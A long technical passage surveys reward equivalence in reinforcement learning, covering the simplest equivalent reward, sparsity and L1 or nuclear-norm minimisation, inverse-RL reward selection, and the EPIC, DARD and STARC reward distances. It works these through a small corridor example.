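A goal usually implies more than a list of best actions. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) use a textbook example of a four-by-three grid with a goal in one square and a fire in another. If the task is only to reach the goal as fast as possible, it doesn't specify whether walking into the fire is worse than staying at the start forever. Most people who set such a task would think it is. Abel and colleagues conclude that an account of tasks should also allow for preferences among bad policies.

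These preferences matter in practice because learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest that preserving the whole policy ordering may be prudent. If a robot in the corridor learns badly, it can end up with one kind of mediocre behaviour under R0 and another under "−1 for left".

A narrow relation also keeps apart rewards that an experiment could distinguish. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a distinction that Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh made in 2016 between representational and experimental ambiguity. Representational ambiguity, such as the choice of scale, leaves nothing to find out, while an observer could resolve experimental ambiguity by watching optimal behaviour in enough different environments. The difference between R0 and "−1 for left" is experimental. Swapping the controls on squares 1 to 3 would reveal it, because an agent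 with R0 would start pushing left there, and an agent that dislikes pushing left, wherever the push takes it, would not. Merging the two rewards would mean treating a difference that has not yet been tested as a difference in notation.

### The case for a wide relation

The opposing argument is that a score should not depend on things nobody has observed. Two robots, one with reward R0 and the other with "−1 for left", walk to the right-hand wall of the corridor and never make a mistake. If equivalent rewards must rank all policies alike, the robots' rewards have minimum complexities of 14.2 and 41.3 bits, and an observer could not tell which figure applies to which robot, however long they watched in this corridor. If equivalent rewards only need the same optimal actions, both robots score 14.2 bits, which the observer can work out.

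If we keep the narrow relation, we cannot make up for missing data by assuming that the agent has the simplest reward that fits. Skalse and Abate prove that any rule for picking one of the rewards that fit can guarantee a correct result for a given purpose only if all of those rewards would have given that result anyway. In the corridor, both robots behave the same way, so a learner using any such rule picks the same reward for both and gets the ranking of policies wrong for at least one of them.

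This theorem allows for every possible true reward, but Skalse and Abate point out that a preference for simple rewards can help if the true reward is probably simple. For example, among rewards that are non-zero for just one of the corridor's eight moves, only the positive multiples of R0 make "right" the single best action on every square. An observer who knew that the agent's reward had this form could therefore recover the whole ranking from perfect behaviour. But someone who is trying to find out how simple the agent's goal is can't assume that it is simple.

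Skalse and Abate also see little point in equivalence relations stricter than requiring two rewards to rank policies the same way in one environment. They base this on the transfer theorem, which shows that behaviour in one environment does not determine what a reward implies under different dynamics. This objection applies to anyone who has to infer the reward from behaviour, but not to an engineer who can read it in the agent's memory.

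### Too big and too small

Jenner and Gleave treat two rewards as equivalent if they differ by potential shaping. They note that this class can be both too big, because shaping can affect learning, and too small, because hardly anyone needs a reward to keep its meaning under all possible dynamics. If some features of the dynamics are known to stay fixed, such as which squares are adjacent, more changes to the reward will preserve the best policy.

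Their experiments show a risk in using a larger class of equivalent rewards. They tried to simplify rewards that two standard algorithms had learned in a ten-by-ten grid, and shaping could not remove the noise. A larger class might have removed it, but the simplified reward might then have led to a different best policy under some other dynamics. They also took the leftover noise as a sign that the algorithms had learned something other than a shaped version of the true reward, and a larger class could have hidden that sign.

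An intermediate option is to require rewards to agree in each of several environments. The resulting class is the intersection of the classes for the separate environments, so its minimum complexity is at least as high as any of theirs. The intersection can be empty if an observer starts from a task rather than a reward. Abel and colleagues prove that for some tasks, a suitable reward exists in each of several environments, but no single reward works in all of them.

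### Matching the relation to the data and the use

The test that Skalse and colleagues use to match data sources to uses also yields a rule for choosing a relation, though no published paper states it in this form. The relation has to meet two conditions:

- If two rewards produce the same data, they count as equivalent. Otherwise the score depends on a difference that the observer can't see.
- If two rewards count as equivalent, they give the same result for the intended use. Otherwise the score merges goals that the user needs to keep apart.

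A relation that meets both conditions exists exactly when the data are sufficient for the use.

Suppose the agent is soft-optimal with a known noise level, and someone wants to know how complex its preferences among policies are in the same corridor. The agent's behaviour determines the reward up to shaping and successor redistribution, so "same ranking" meets both conditions. "Shaping and scaling only" fails the first condition because it separates rewards that differ only on impossible moves, and "same optimal actions" fails the second.

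If the agent never makes a mistake, the observer can't answer the same question, because the agent's behaviour doesn't reveal the ranking. The observer can still ask how complex a goal is needed to account for the agent's best actions in this corridor. "Same optimal actions" is the right relation for that question, provided that the agent sometimes takes each action that ties for best. If the agent always breaks ties the same way, the data don't determine even that equivalence class, and the observer has to use the feasible set with a two-part code.

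For predictions about other environments, two rewards should count as equivalent only if they differ by nothing more than shaping and scaling. Checking this requires either access to the rewards themselves or observations from environments that allow the moves that are impossible here.

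## How is the simplest equivalent reward found?

Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so no program can take an arbitrary reward and always return the equivalent one with the shortest description. In practice, people minimise a computable measure of complexity instead. Jenner and Gleave replace a learned reward with the equivalent one that has the lowest J, where J is such a measure. They leave open which rewards count as equivalent and which J to use. They call this preprocessing because it simplifies a learned reward before anyone looks at a picture of it.

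Their experiments allow potential shaping but not positive scaling, because their pictures can show rewards of any size. The search is then over potentials:

$$\min_{\Phi}\;J\big(R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big)$$

In a grid, the potential is a table with one number per square. In environments with infinitely many states, a small neural network usually calculates it. Either way, the program uses gradient descent, which means it starts from some potential and repeatedly changes it a little in the direction that lowers the reward's measured complexity. This requires only the value that the learned reward gives to each move, not how the reward works inside.

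Jenner and Gleave try two kinds of cost. The first is low for sparse rewards, which are zero on most moves:

$$J_{\text{sparse}}(r)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(r(s,a,s'))\big],\qquad f(x)=|x|\ \text{ or }\ \log(1+|x|)$$

With f(x) = |x|, this is the L1 norm divided by the number of moves, if all moves count equally. The logarithm grows more slowly, so one large reward costs less than several medium ones. The second kind of cost is low for smooth rewards, which change little from one move to the next:

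$$J_{\text{smooth}}(r)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(r_t-r_{t+1})\big]$$

Here r_t and r_{t+1} are the rewards for successive moves. Someone reading a smooth reward can follow the trend instead of checking every move. Jenner and Gleave don't think any single cost function captures what makes a reward readable, so they suggest minimising several and showing people all the results.

A smooth reward can have a long description. An agent that walks right from square 1 of the corridor receives 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on under R0, so its reward changes by 1 in total. Under R0 shaped with Φ(s) = s, it receives 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and so on, a total change of 0.2. However, the shaped reward takes 67.2 bits to write down, compared with 14.2 for R0.

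The result also depends on which moves are averaged. If only moves to the right are included, shaping R0 with the optimal return brings every one of these costs to zero. All the information is then in the moves to the left, which the average leaves out. Jenner and Gleave average over all possible moves in their grids.

### Hand-made and learned rewards

The first test used rewards that Jenner and Gleave had deliberately made hard to read. In a ten-by-ten grid, the original reward was 1 on a goal square in the top right corner and 0 everywhere else. They made three shaped versions of it, using the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, and random numbers. Minimising either cost turned all three into something close to the original. The method also worked for a reward that favoured a diagonal path to the goal. That reward isn't sparse, but it still has a lower cost than its shaped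 versions.

The second test used the learned rewards from which shaping could not remove the noise. One algorithm had learned its rewards from demonstrations and the other from comparisons of trajectories. After preprocessing, the goal was somewhat easier to see in the rewards learned from comparisons, but the rewards learned from demonstrations were even further from the true reward.

Jenner and Gleave also used mountain car, a standard task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to escape a valley. They simulated a noisy judge that compared fragments of trajectories, and trained a reward on its choices. In one run, they first shaped the true reward with an optimal value function to imitate the shaping in human feedback. Preprocessing made both learned rewards simpler, especially the one from the run with shaping, but some noise remained.

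Noise may remain because the search missed a simpler equivalent reward or because there was none to find. To tell these apart, Jenner and Gleave shaped the true mountain car reward themselves and ran the same search on it. With the logarithmic costs, the search undid two simple shapings exactly, apart from a constant, and greatly simplified a more complicated one. Since the search can remove shaping, the noise that remains in a learned reward is probably an error in what the algorithm learned. A high minimum bit count for a learned reward may therefore reflect poor learning rather than a complicated goal.

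### Why the sparsest reward is hard to find

In the corridor code, a reward with fewer non-zero entries always takes fewer bits, so the shortest equivalent reward is the sparsest one. A search can find it by trying every set of moves, smallest first. For each set, the search checks whether some potential makes the reward zero on all the other moves, which only requires solving linear equations. The corridor has eight moves, so there are 256 sets.

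This quickly becomes impractical. In a ten-by-ten grid where the agent can stay put or step to a neighbouring square, there are 460 moves and about 10²⁰ ways to choose ten of them. Gradient descent doesn't help, because the number of non-zero entries usually stays the same when the potential changes slightly. If all eight entries in the corridor are non-zero, they remain non-zero after any small enough change, so the gradient is zero. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* notes that maximising sparsity is hard in general, and that the usual substitute is a version of the L1 norm.

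The L1 norm does have a slope, and minimising it is a linear programme, a problem in which the quantity to minimise and all the constraints are linear. To write it this way, give each move i a bound t_i on the size of its reward and minimise the sum of the bounds:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,t}\ \sum_i t_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad -t_i\;\le\;R_i+\gamma\Phi(s'_i)-\Phi(s_i)\;\le\;t_i$$

At the minimum, each bound equals the absolute value of its reward. The corridor has 12 unknowns (eight bounds and four potentials) and 16 inequalities. Standard software solves much larger linear programmes. A solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall.

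### A proof that R0 is the smallest

Every linear programme has a companion problem, its dual, whose solution proves that the first solution is optimal. For the corridor, the dual solution is a weight for each move. We can interpret these weights by comparing two walks from square 4. On the first, the agent pushes right once and then goes left for ever. On the second, it goes left from the start. The table shows how often the agent makes each move on each walk, with later moves discounted as usual.

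| Move | Right once, then left | Left from the start | Weight (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left on square 1 | 6.561 | 7.29 | −0.729 |
| Left on square 2 | 0.729 | 0.81 | −0.081 |
| Left on square 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | −0.09 |
| Left on square 4 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Right on square 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right on squares 1 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying each reward by its weight and adding the results gives the difference in return between the two walks, which is 1 under R0. Shaping changes both returns by the same amount because both walks start on square 4, so the weighted sum is 1 for every shaped version of R0. For example, with Φ(s) = s, the five non-zero terms are 0.0729, 0.0891, 0.108, 0.13 and 0.6, which add up to 1.

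No weight is larger than 1 in absolute value, so the weighted sum can't exceed the sum of the absolute rewards:

$$1=\sum_i w_iR'_i\;\le\;\sum_i|w_i|\,|R'_i|\;\le\;\sum_i|R'_i|$$

So no shaped version has an L1 norm below 1, and R0 is the only one with a norm of exactly 1. Any shaped version with that norm must be zero wherever the weight is smaller than 1 in absolute value, which leaves only the push to the right on square 4, with a reward of 1.

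The same method works for any reward in a finite environment. Any set of weights between −1 and 1 gives a lower bound on the L1 norm if the weighted sum of every shaping is zero. The best such bound equals the minimum, so anyone given a reward and its weights can check with simple arithmetic that the reward has the smallest L1 norm in its class.

### When the smallest reward is not the sparsest

For R0, the smallest reward in the class is also the sparsest, but this isn't always true. Suppose the reward is 1 for crossing from square 2 to square 3, −1 for crossing back and 0 for everything else. It has two non-zero entries and an L1 norm of 2, and it takes 24.0 bits. No equivalent reward has fewer non-zero entries, because a single entry can't produce its curls, which are 0.1 on both squares 2 and 3.

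A potential of about 0.47 on square 1, 0.53 on square 2, −0.53 on square 3 and −0.47 on square 4 gives the minimum L1 norm, 0.295. The new reward is −0.1 for going left on square 2, 0.1 for going right on square 3, and −0.047 and 0.047 for pushing against the left and right walls. It has four non-zero entries and takes 41.3 bits. Minimising the L1 norm selects this reward because the absolute values of four small entries add up to less than those of two large ones.

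The logarithmic cost can favour the sparser reward, but only if the reward values are large. With rewards of 1 and −1 for crossing, the four-entry reward still has the lower cost. If we multiply all the rewards by the same factor, the two-entry reward has the lower cost once the factor exceeds 180. Which reward is chosen therefore depends on the scale, even though the scale doesn't affect the ranking of policies. The logarithmic cost can also have several local minima, so gradient descent may stop at a poor one.

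Restricting candidates to a small L1 norm seems to help when the true reward is sparse. In experiments from *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), this restriction brought the recovered reward much closer to the expert's. The paper attributes the improvement to sparsity. An observer who doesn't know whether the agent's reward is sparse can't rely on this improvement.

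One can also minimise the L1 norm over every reward that makes a given policy optimal. This needs a further condition, because the zero reward is in that set and has the smallest norm. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) uses a linear programme that subtracts a margin from the cost. The margin measures how much better the expert's action is than the next best one, summed over all states:

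$$\min_r\;-\sum_s\text{margin}(s)+\lambda\lVert r\rVert_1$$

The reward here depends only on the state, and no entry may exceed a fixed size. In the corridor, suppose the policy is to go right everywhere and the limit is 1. If λ is below 1.62, the solution is 1 on square 4 and −1 on every other square. If λ is between 2 and 5.42, it is 1 on square 4 and 0 elsewhere. If λ is above 5.42, it is 0 everywhere. The observer's choice of λ therefore partly determines how complex the goal turns out to be.

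### Rewards that change as rarely as possible

In one case, a program can find the sparsest solution exactly and quickly. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Mohamad Louai Shehab, Alperen Tercan and Necmiye Ozay study soft-optimal agents that act for a fixed number of steps and whose reward may change at any step. For example, an animal might explore at first, head for water when it gets thirsty, and later go home. Many rewards fit such behaviour, and a reward that changes at every step can explain any policy, so Shehab and colleagues look for the one with the fewest changes.

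The algorithm works backwards from the last step. It finds the longest final stretch that a single constant reward can explain, marks a change in reward just before it, and then repeats this on the earlier steps. It finds the start of each stretch by binary search, testing whether a set of linear equations has a solution for each starting point it tries. The running time is polynomial in the number of steps, states and actions.

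Taking the longest stretch each time works because the stretches don't constrain one another. Whether a constant reward can explain a stretch depends only on the policy during that stretch, and not on the values of the states at its end. Suppose the reward r explains it for one set of end values, and we add δ(s) to the end value of each state s. The reward r(s,a) + δ(s) − γE[δ(s')] then explains the same policy. It is still constant over time, because the added shaping is the same at every step. (The published proof changes the reward only at the last step of the stretch, so the reward would no longer be constant. Using the same shaping throughout repairs the proof.)

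No other solution can have its last change earlier than the algorithm's, because the algorithm already picks the longest final stretch that a constant reward can explain. The same argument applies to the second-last change, and so on back to the start. Any other solution therefore needs at least as many changes.

Shehab and colleagues tested this in a windy five-by-five grid with five actions and 50 steps. They drew ten random rewards, each with five changes at random times. A reward for one step has 125 entries, one for each combination of square and action. A separate reward for every step therefore requires 6,250 numbers, while a reward with five changes requires 750 because it consists of six one-step rewards.

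When the algorithm had only a sample of trajectories, it used a range for each action's probability instead of an exact value, and accepted any reward that fitted some policy within these ranges. The next table gives average results. Agreement measures how well the recovered stretches match the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the average for random guessing.

| Trajectories | Agreement | Changes found |
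|---|---|---|
| Exact policy known | 1.000 | 5.0 |
| 8,000,000 | 1.000 | 5.0 |
| 4,000,000 | 0.968 | 4.8 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.881 | 4.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.726 | 3.5 |
| 800,000 | 0.674 | 3.0 |
| 400,000 | 0.566 | 2.0 |
| 200,000 | 0.393 | 1.1 |

A rough calculation suggests why the algorithm needs so much data. If 200,000 trajectories spread evenly over the 25 squares, each square gets 8,000 visits per step. At the paper's confidence level of 99.99%, the logarithm of a probability near 0.2 is then uncertain by about 0.14. The changes in the rewards were random numbers between 0 and an upper limit that ranged from 0.1 to 0.4, which made many of them too small to detect. With 8 million trajectories, the uncertainty falls to about 0.02.

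The algorithm never found more than five changes. The true reward has five changes and is one of the candidates as long as the true policy lies within the ranges, so the minimum can't be higher than five. With less data, the ranges are wider and a simpler reward fits. A class minimum estimated this way from limited data therefore tends to be too low, and an agent can seem to have a simpler goal only because nobody has watched it for long.

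### Rewards built from few features

Shehab and colleagues also look for rewards that combine a small number of features, such as being at home or being at the water, with weights that change over time. The observer doesn't know what the features are or how many there are. If we write the reward for each step as one column of a table, every column is a weighted sum of the same few features. The table's rank is the smallest number of features that can produce it.

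Minimising the rank is as hard in general as maximising sparsity. Any table has a list of non-negative numbers called singular values, and its rank is the number of them that aren't zero. A computer can efficiently minimise their sum, called the nuclear norm, as a substitute for the rank, just as it can minimise the L1 norm as a substitute for the number of non-zero entries.

In the test, the true reward had two features, home and water, whose weights drifted randomly. Minimising the nuclear norm recovered both features, and with less noise than an earlier method that assumes this kind of drift. But the earlier method is slow, so it learned from far fewer trajectories. Many different pairs of features can produce the same table, so Shehab and colleagues used the true features to choose which pair to display.

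They then tested whether the recovered reward still worked in two new grids, one with extra walls and one with sticky squares, where every action leaves the agent in place with probability 0.8. The table gives the log-likelihood, under the policy each method produces, of the behaviour of an agent with the true reward. Higher numbers (closer to zero) are better.

| Policy | Grid with walls | Grid with sticky squares |
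|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true reward | −1.2495 | −1.2223 |
| Optimal for the reward with the lowest nuclear norm | −1.2516 | −1.2438 |
| Copied from the old grid | −1.2851 | −1.3021 |
| Optimal for the earlier method's reward | −1.3546 | −1.2778 |
| Optimal for a single reward that never changes | −1.3236 | −1.3279 |

In the grid with walls, the reward with the lowest nuclear norm closes 94% of the gap between copying the old policy and knowing the true reward. In the sticky grid, it closes 73%. The reward that never changes does worse than copying in both grids, even though the method used to find it was given the true features. These results are good evidence that looking for a simple reward can help when the true reward is simple in the same way, as it was here by design.

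### Choosing a reward for other reasons

Many methods return a single reward without trying to make it short, and some of them choose one that is easy to estimate. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) start from the logarithm of a soft-optimal policy and choose the shaping that minimizes the average squared reward, giving more weight to moves the expert makes more often. They describe this reward as a representative of its class and don't claim that it is the expert's true reward. Its advantage is that errors in the estimated log-policy don't grow when the reward is calculated from that estimate.

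For the soft-optimal agent in the corridor, the least-squares reward is 0.29 for pushing right on square 4 and between −0.63 and −0.77 for the other seven moves. The agent spends 71% of its time pushing right on square 4, so lowering the reward for that move reduces the average squared reward, even though it makes the other seven entries non-zero. This reward takes 67.2 bits. If all moves count equally, the least-squares rule instead gives the reward with zero divergence, which is what remains after Jenner and colleagues remove the gradient from a reward.

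Another approach is to choose the reward according to its intended use. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the example of a driver who is late and drives at 100 km/h where the limit is 50. This behavior fits a reward under which the driver always likes to go fast, and also one under which the driver breaks the limit only when late. The reward will be used to predict the driver's speed on a day when the driver isn't late. The first reward predicts 100 km/h and the second 50, so choosing either risks an error of 50. A reward that predicts 75 can be wrong by at most 25, even though it isn't one of the two that fit.

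In general, they choose the reward whose worst error is smallest, where the worst case is over every reward that fits the data:

$$\min_{x}\;\max_{r\ \text{fits}}\;\text{error}(r,x)$$

The error depends on the intended use, so two uses may need two different rewards. In the corridor, the set of rewards for which going right everywhere is optimal includes the zero reward. This is the shortest reward in the set, but the worst choice for planning in the same corridor. It makes all plans equally good, so someone who uses it may plan to go left for ever and collect nothing if the true reward is R0. If they use R0 instead, they will go right, which is optimal under every reward in the set.

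The best choice for one use can also be simpler than any reward that fits. A later version of the paper, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), considers the rewards (1, 1, 1), (−1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1) and all their weighted averages. If error is measured as the largest difference in any entry, the best choice is (0, 0, 0), which is never off by more than 1. This reward isn't in the set, because the entries of every reward in the set add up to at least 1. The length of a reward chosen this way therefore doesn't measure how complex the agent's goal is.

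*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, by the same two authors, proposes a compromise. It averages over the rewards that fit instead of guarding against the worst case. Expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, so the policy with the lowest average regret is optimal for the average reward, or centroid. The set of rewards that fit is unbounded, so the average has to be over a bounded part of it. The paper bounds the values of states and actions in a way that treats all policies alike. If it simply let every entry of the reward range from −1 to 1, some policies would fit more of the candidate rewards than others.

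With these bounds, the centroid has a simple formula. If the expert is optimal and always takes the same action in a given state, the centroid is 1 for the action the expert takes in each state and 0 for the others, up to scaling and adding a constant. For a soft-optimal expert that can reach every state, it is log π. Both rewards just encode the policy. In grids where the arrow controls were reversed, agents that optimised the centroid mostly repeated the expert's actions instead of heading for the same places.

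In the corridor, the centroid for an agent that always goes right is 1 for every move to the right. It has one non-zero entry per square, so its length in the corridor code grows with the number of squares, while the length of R0 hardly grows.

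## How do EPIC, DARD and STARC measure the distance between rewards?

An equivalence relation sorts pairs of rewards into equivalent and not equivalent, but it doesn't measure how much two rewards differ. An engineer who compares a learned reward with the true one usually wants that measure. Subtracting one table of rewards from the other doesn't reliably show how differently they rank policies. In the corridor, R0 and R0 shaped with the optimal return rank all policies the same way, but the L2 norm of their difference is 3.23. The rewards 0.01 × R0 and −0.01 × R0 rank all policies in opposite orders, but they are only 0.02 apart.

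In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) considered the smallest distance between members of two equivalence classes. That distance is always zero, because every class contains rewards scaled down arbitrarily close to the zero reward. To get a usable number, they fixed one reward, took its smallest distance to the other reward's class, and divided by its distance to the class of the zero reward. The result can depend on which reward is fixed, and one set of comparisons took 31 hours to compute.

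EPIC and its successors, DARD and STARC, reduce each reward to a canonical form, divide that form by its size to remove the scale, and measure the distance between the results. This gives a pseudometric, which behaves like an ordinary distance except that two different rewards can have a distance of zero.

### EPIC: no dynamics needed

Gleave and colleagues call their distance EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. Its canonical form is

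$$C_{\text{EPIC}}(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The user picks a distribution over states and another over actions, then draws S and S' independently from the first and A from the second. Shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the first term. The average over moves out of s also contains −Φ(s), so subtracting that average cancels the −Φ(s) in the first term. The average over moves out of s' cancels the γΦ(s'), and the last term removes the remaining constant.

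To remove the scale and measure the distance in one step, EPIC uses the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical forms over a chosen set of moves, the coverage distribution:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2)=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 when the correlation is 1 and 1 when the correlation is −1. If the canonical form and the coverage use the same distributions, the distance equals half the L2 distance between the canonical forms after each is scaled to length 1.

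EPIC ignores the dynamics, since it samples S' whether or not the agent could get there. It can therefore detect differences that would appear only in another environment. Gleave and colleagues give an example of two rewards, Path and Cliff, in a three-by-three grid. Both have the same best policy if every move succeeds. If the agent may slip, the best policy under Cliff takes a penalty of 1 to avoid squares with a penalty of 4, and the best policy under Path doesn't. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27. Someone who trained a policy on each in the grid without slipping could conclude that they were the same.

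### DARD: staying near possible moves

In the corridor, 24 of the 32 combinations of square, action and next square can't happen, so three quarters of the rewards in EPIC's averages belong to impossible moves. That does no harm if someone wrote the reward by hand and meant every entry. But a learned reward is unreliable on these moves, because its training data contain none of them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A network that has only seen robots roll will still output a reward for teleporting, but that reward will be meaningless.

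Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance or DARD, draws next states from a model of the environment:

$$C_{\text{DARD}}(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

Now S' is a state the agent can reach from s, and S'' is one it can reach from s'. The Pearson distance works as before. Shaping still cancels, but the last term includes some impossible moves from S' to S'', because S'' is reachable from s' but not always from S'. For the move from square 4 to square 3, for example, S' can be 4 and S'' can be 2, two squares away.

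Skalse and colleagues also object that the last term depends on both s and s' in a way that no potential can, so the transformed reward is generally not a shaped version of the original, and it is unclear whether the two rank policies the same way. They add that applying the transformation twice can give a different result from applying it once.

### STARC: removing redistribution as well

STARC stands for Standardised Reward Comparison and is a family of distances. Each member combines a canonicalisation function c, which removes shaping and successor redistribution, with a norm n and a metric m that is equivalent to some norm up to constant factors:

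$$d(R_1,R_2)=m\big(s(R_1),s(R_2)\big),\qquad s(R)=\frac{c(R)}{n(c(R))}$$

If c(R) is zero everywhere, s(R) is zero too. Skalse and colleagues give two ways to build c. In value-adjusted levelling, one picks any policy π, computes its expected return V^π under R, and uses that return as a potential:

$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'\sim p(\cdot|s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S')+\gamma V^{\pi}(S')-V^{\pi}(s)\big]$$

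Shaping with Φ lowers V^π(s) by Φ(s), which cancels the shaping term. Averaging over the next state removes redistribution. The policy π must be the same for both rewards, but it doesn't have to perform well.

The other way is the minimal-norm form, which is the reward with the smallest L2 norm among all those that differ from R by shaping and redistribution. Both constructions depend on the dynamics, but levelling needs only samples of what happens after each action, not the transition probabilities.

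| | Removes | Dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Shaping, scaling | Not needed |
| DARD | Shaping, scaling | A transition model, which may be learned |
| STARC | Shaping, redistribution, scaling | Samples are enough for levelling |

STARC distances ignore exactly those differences between rewards that, by the theorem on policy orderings, don't change how policies are ranked. So for every STARC distance, d(R₁, R₂) = 0 if and only if R₁ and R₂ rank all policies the same way in the given environment.

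### The distances in the corridor

The next table shows three canonical forms of R0, before scaling.

| Square | Action | R0 | Smallest L2 norm | Levelled, random policy | Levelled, always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 0 | −0.122 | −0.077 | −0.729 |
| 1 | right | 0 | −0.109 | 0.077 | 0 |
| 2 | left | 0 | −0.135 | −0.247 | −1.539 |
| 2 | right | 0 | −0.098 | 0.247 | 0 |
| 3 | left | 0 | −0.150 | −0.472 | −1.71 |
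| 3 | right | 0 | −0.089 | 0.472 | 0 |
| 4 | left | 0 | −0.167 | −0.802 | −1.9 |
| 4 | right | 1 | 0.870 | 0.802 | 0 |

The last column is R0 shaped with the optimal return, because levelling with the optimal policy uses that return as the potential. With a random policy, the entries on each square are equal and opposite, because they measure each action's gain or loss relative to the average and so must average to zero.

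To compare the methods, we use half the L2 distance between normalised minimal-norm forms as the STARC distance, so that it runs from 0 to 1 like EPIC. For EPIC and DARD, we treat all squares and both actions as equally likely, draw each action separately, and compute the correlation over the eight possible moves. R0 needs values for impossible moves here, so we assume it gives 1 for pushing right on square 4 wherever the agent lands. We also apply "−1 for left" wherever the agent lands.

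| Pair of rewards | Plain L2, possible moves | EPIC | DARD | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, and R0 shaped with the optimal return | 3.23 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R0, and R0 paid only if the agent stays on square 4 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0 |
| R0, and −1 for every move left | 2.24 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 × R0, and −0.01 × R0 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rewards in the second row differ only on moves that never happen in the corridor. EPIC's distance includes the whole difference, DARD's includes only the part that enters through its last term, and STARC's includes none of it. EPIC's distance is the useful one if someone may replace the right-hand wall with a chute.

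In the third row, every method puts the two rewards well apart, even though both make "always right" the best policy. An agent that optimises either reward perfectly loses nothing under the other, but the two rewards rank bad policies differently. Switching from "left except on square 4" to "right except on square 4" is an improvement under "−1 for left", but under R0 it loses 29% of the gap between the best and worst policies. STARC measures the risk of such changes, whether or not the agent ever reaches the best policy.

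The same pairs of rewards have distance zero under every STARC metric, but the size of a non-zero distance also depends on the metric. If we use half the L2 distance each time, R0 and "−1 for left" are 0.35 apart with the minimal-norm form, 0.29 when levelling with the random policy, and 0.15 when levelling with "always right".

### Bounds on regret

Suppose someone optimises R₂ when they should have optimised R₁. They move from a policy π₁ to some policy π₂ that R₂ ranks at least as high. The worst case is the move that loses the most under R₁, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. Call that share W(R₁, R₂). Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance bounds it on both sides:

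$$L\,d(R_1,R_2)\;\le\;W(R_1,R_2)\;\le\;U\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

The share is defined only if some policies do better than others under R₁. The constants L and U are positive and depend on the environment and the chosen metric, but not on the rewards. Skalse and colleagues call a distance sound if it has the upper bound and complete if it has the lower one.

The upper bound follows from the largest difference between corresponding entries of the two standardised rewards. If that difference is at most ε, then any policy's returns under the two rewards differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 10ε in the corridor. So if one policy is at least as good as another under one reward, it can be at most 20ε worse than that policy under the other reward. All norms on a finite table agree up to constant factors, so the same reasoning works for any norm, with a different constant.

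The lower bound uses the fact that expected return is a linear function on the region of occupancy measures. If the standardised forms of R₁ and R₂ differ, their returns increase in different directions. The region contains a small ball, so we can move across it in a direction that lowers the return under R₁ and leaves the return under R₂ unchanged. The loss grows with the angle between the two directions of increase, which grows with the distance between the rewards.

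Any two distances with both bounds therefore agree up to constant factors, and Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve substantially on STARC. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the constant factors can be large. For example, the three metrics that gave 0.35, 0.29 and 0.15 for one pair of rewards are all equivalent up to constant factors.

EPIC has only an upper bound, of a different form. If π₁ is optimal for R₁ and π₂ is optimal for R₂, Gleave and colleagues prove that

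$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\;\le\;\frac{16K\,\lVert R_1\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2)$$

J₁ is the expected return under R₁, and K is large if the coverage distribution rarely includes moves that the optimal policies make. If coverage is spread evenly over all 32 combinations in the corridor, K can be 32, which makes the factor in front of the norm 16 × 32 × 10 = 5,120. No policy can collect more than 10 under R0, so the bound is informative only for tiny distances.

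Skalse and colleagues object mainly to the norm of R₁ in this bound. The norm can be very large even when the choice of policy hardly matters, and the bound then allows the largest possible loss. In the corridor, for example, we can add to both R0 and −R0 a reward of 100 for pushing left on square 4 and landing on square 1, which can't happen. With even coverage of all 32 combinations, the EPIC distance between the two rewards drops from 1 to about 0.02, although they still rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that such pairs exist in every environment, so EPIC is not sound by their definition.

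EPIC isn't complete either. It gives a positive distance to some pairs of rewards that rank policies the same way under all dynamics, such as two rewards that assign 1 and 0.5 to two outcomes of one action, but in opposite order. DARD isn't complete either, and Wulfe and colleagues don't prove an upper bound for it.

Gleave and colleagues had already pointed out that no distance can give a lower bound on regret that holds in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies have the same return, so no choice of reward can cause regret. A lower bound therefore has to take the dynamics into account, and an upper bound that holds under any dynamics has to cover the worst case. Skalse and colleagues reply that a user who cares about a new environment can compute STARC with samples from it. This works if those samples are available before the reward is used.

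When a reward will be used to score paths rather than to choose a policy, Lazzati and Metelli measure distance as the largest difference between the returns that two rewards give any path. R0 and its version shaped with the optimal return are 10 apart by this measure, because the shaping takes 10 off the return of every path that starts on square 4.

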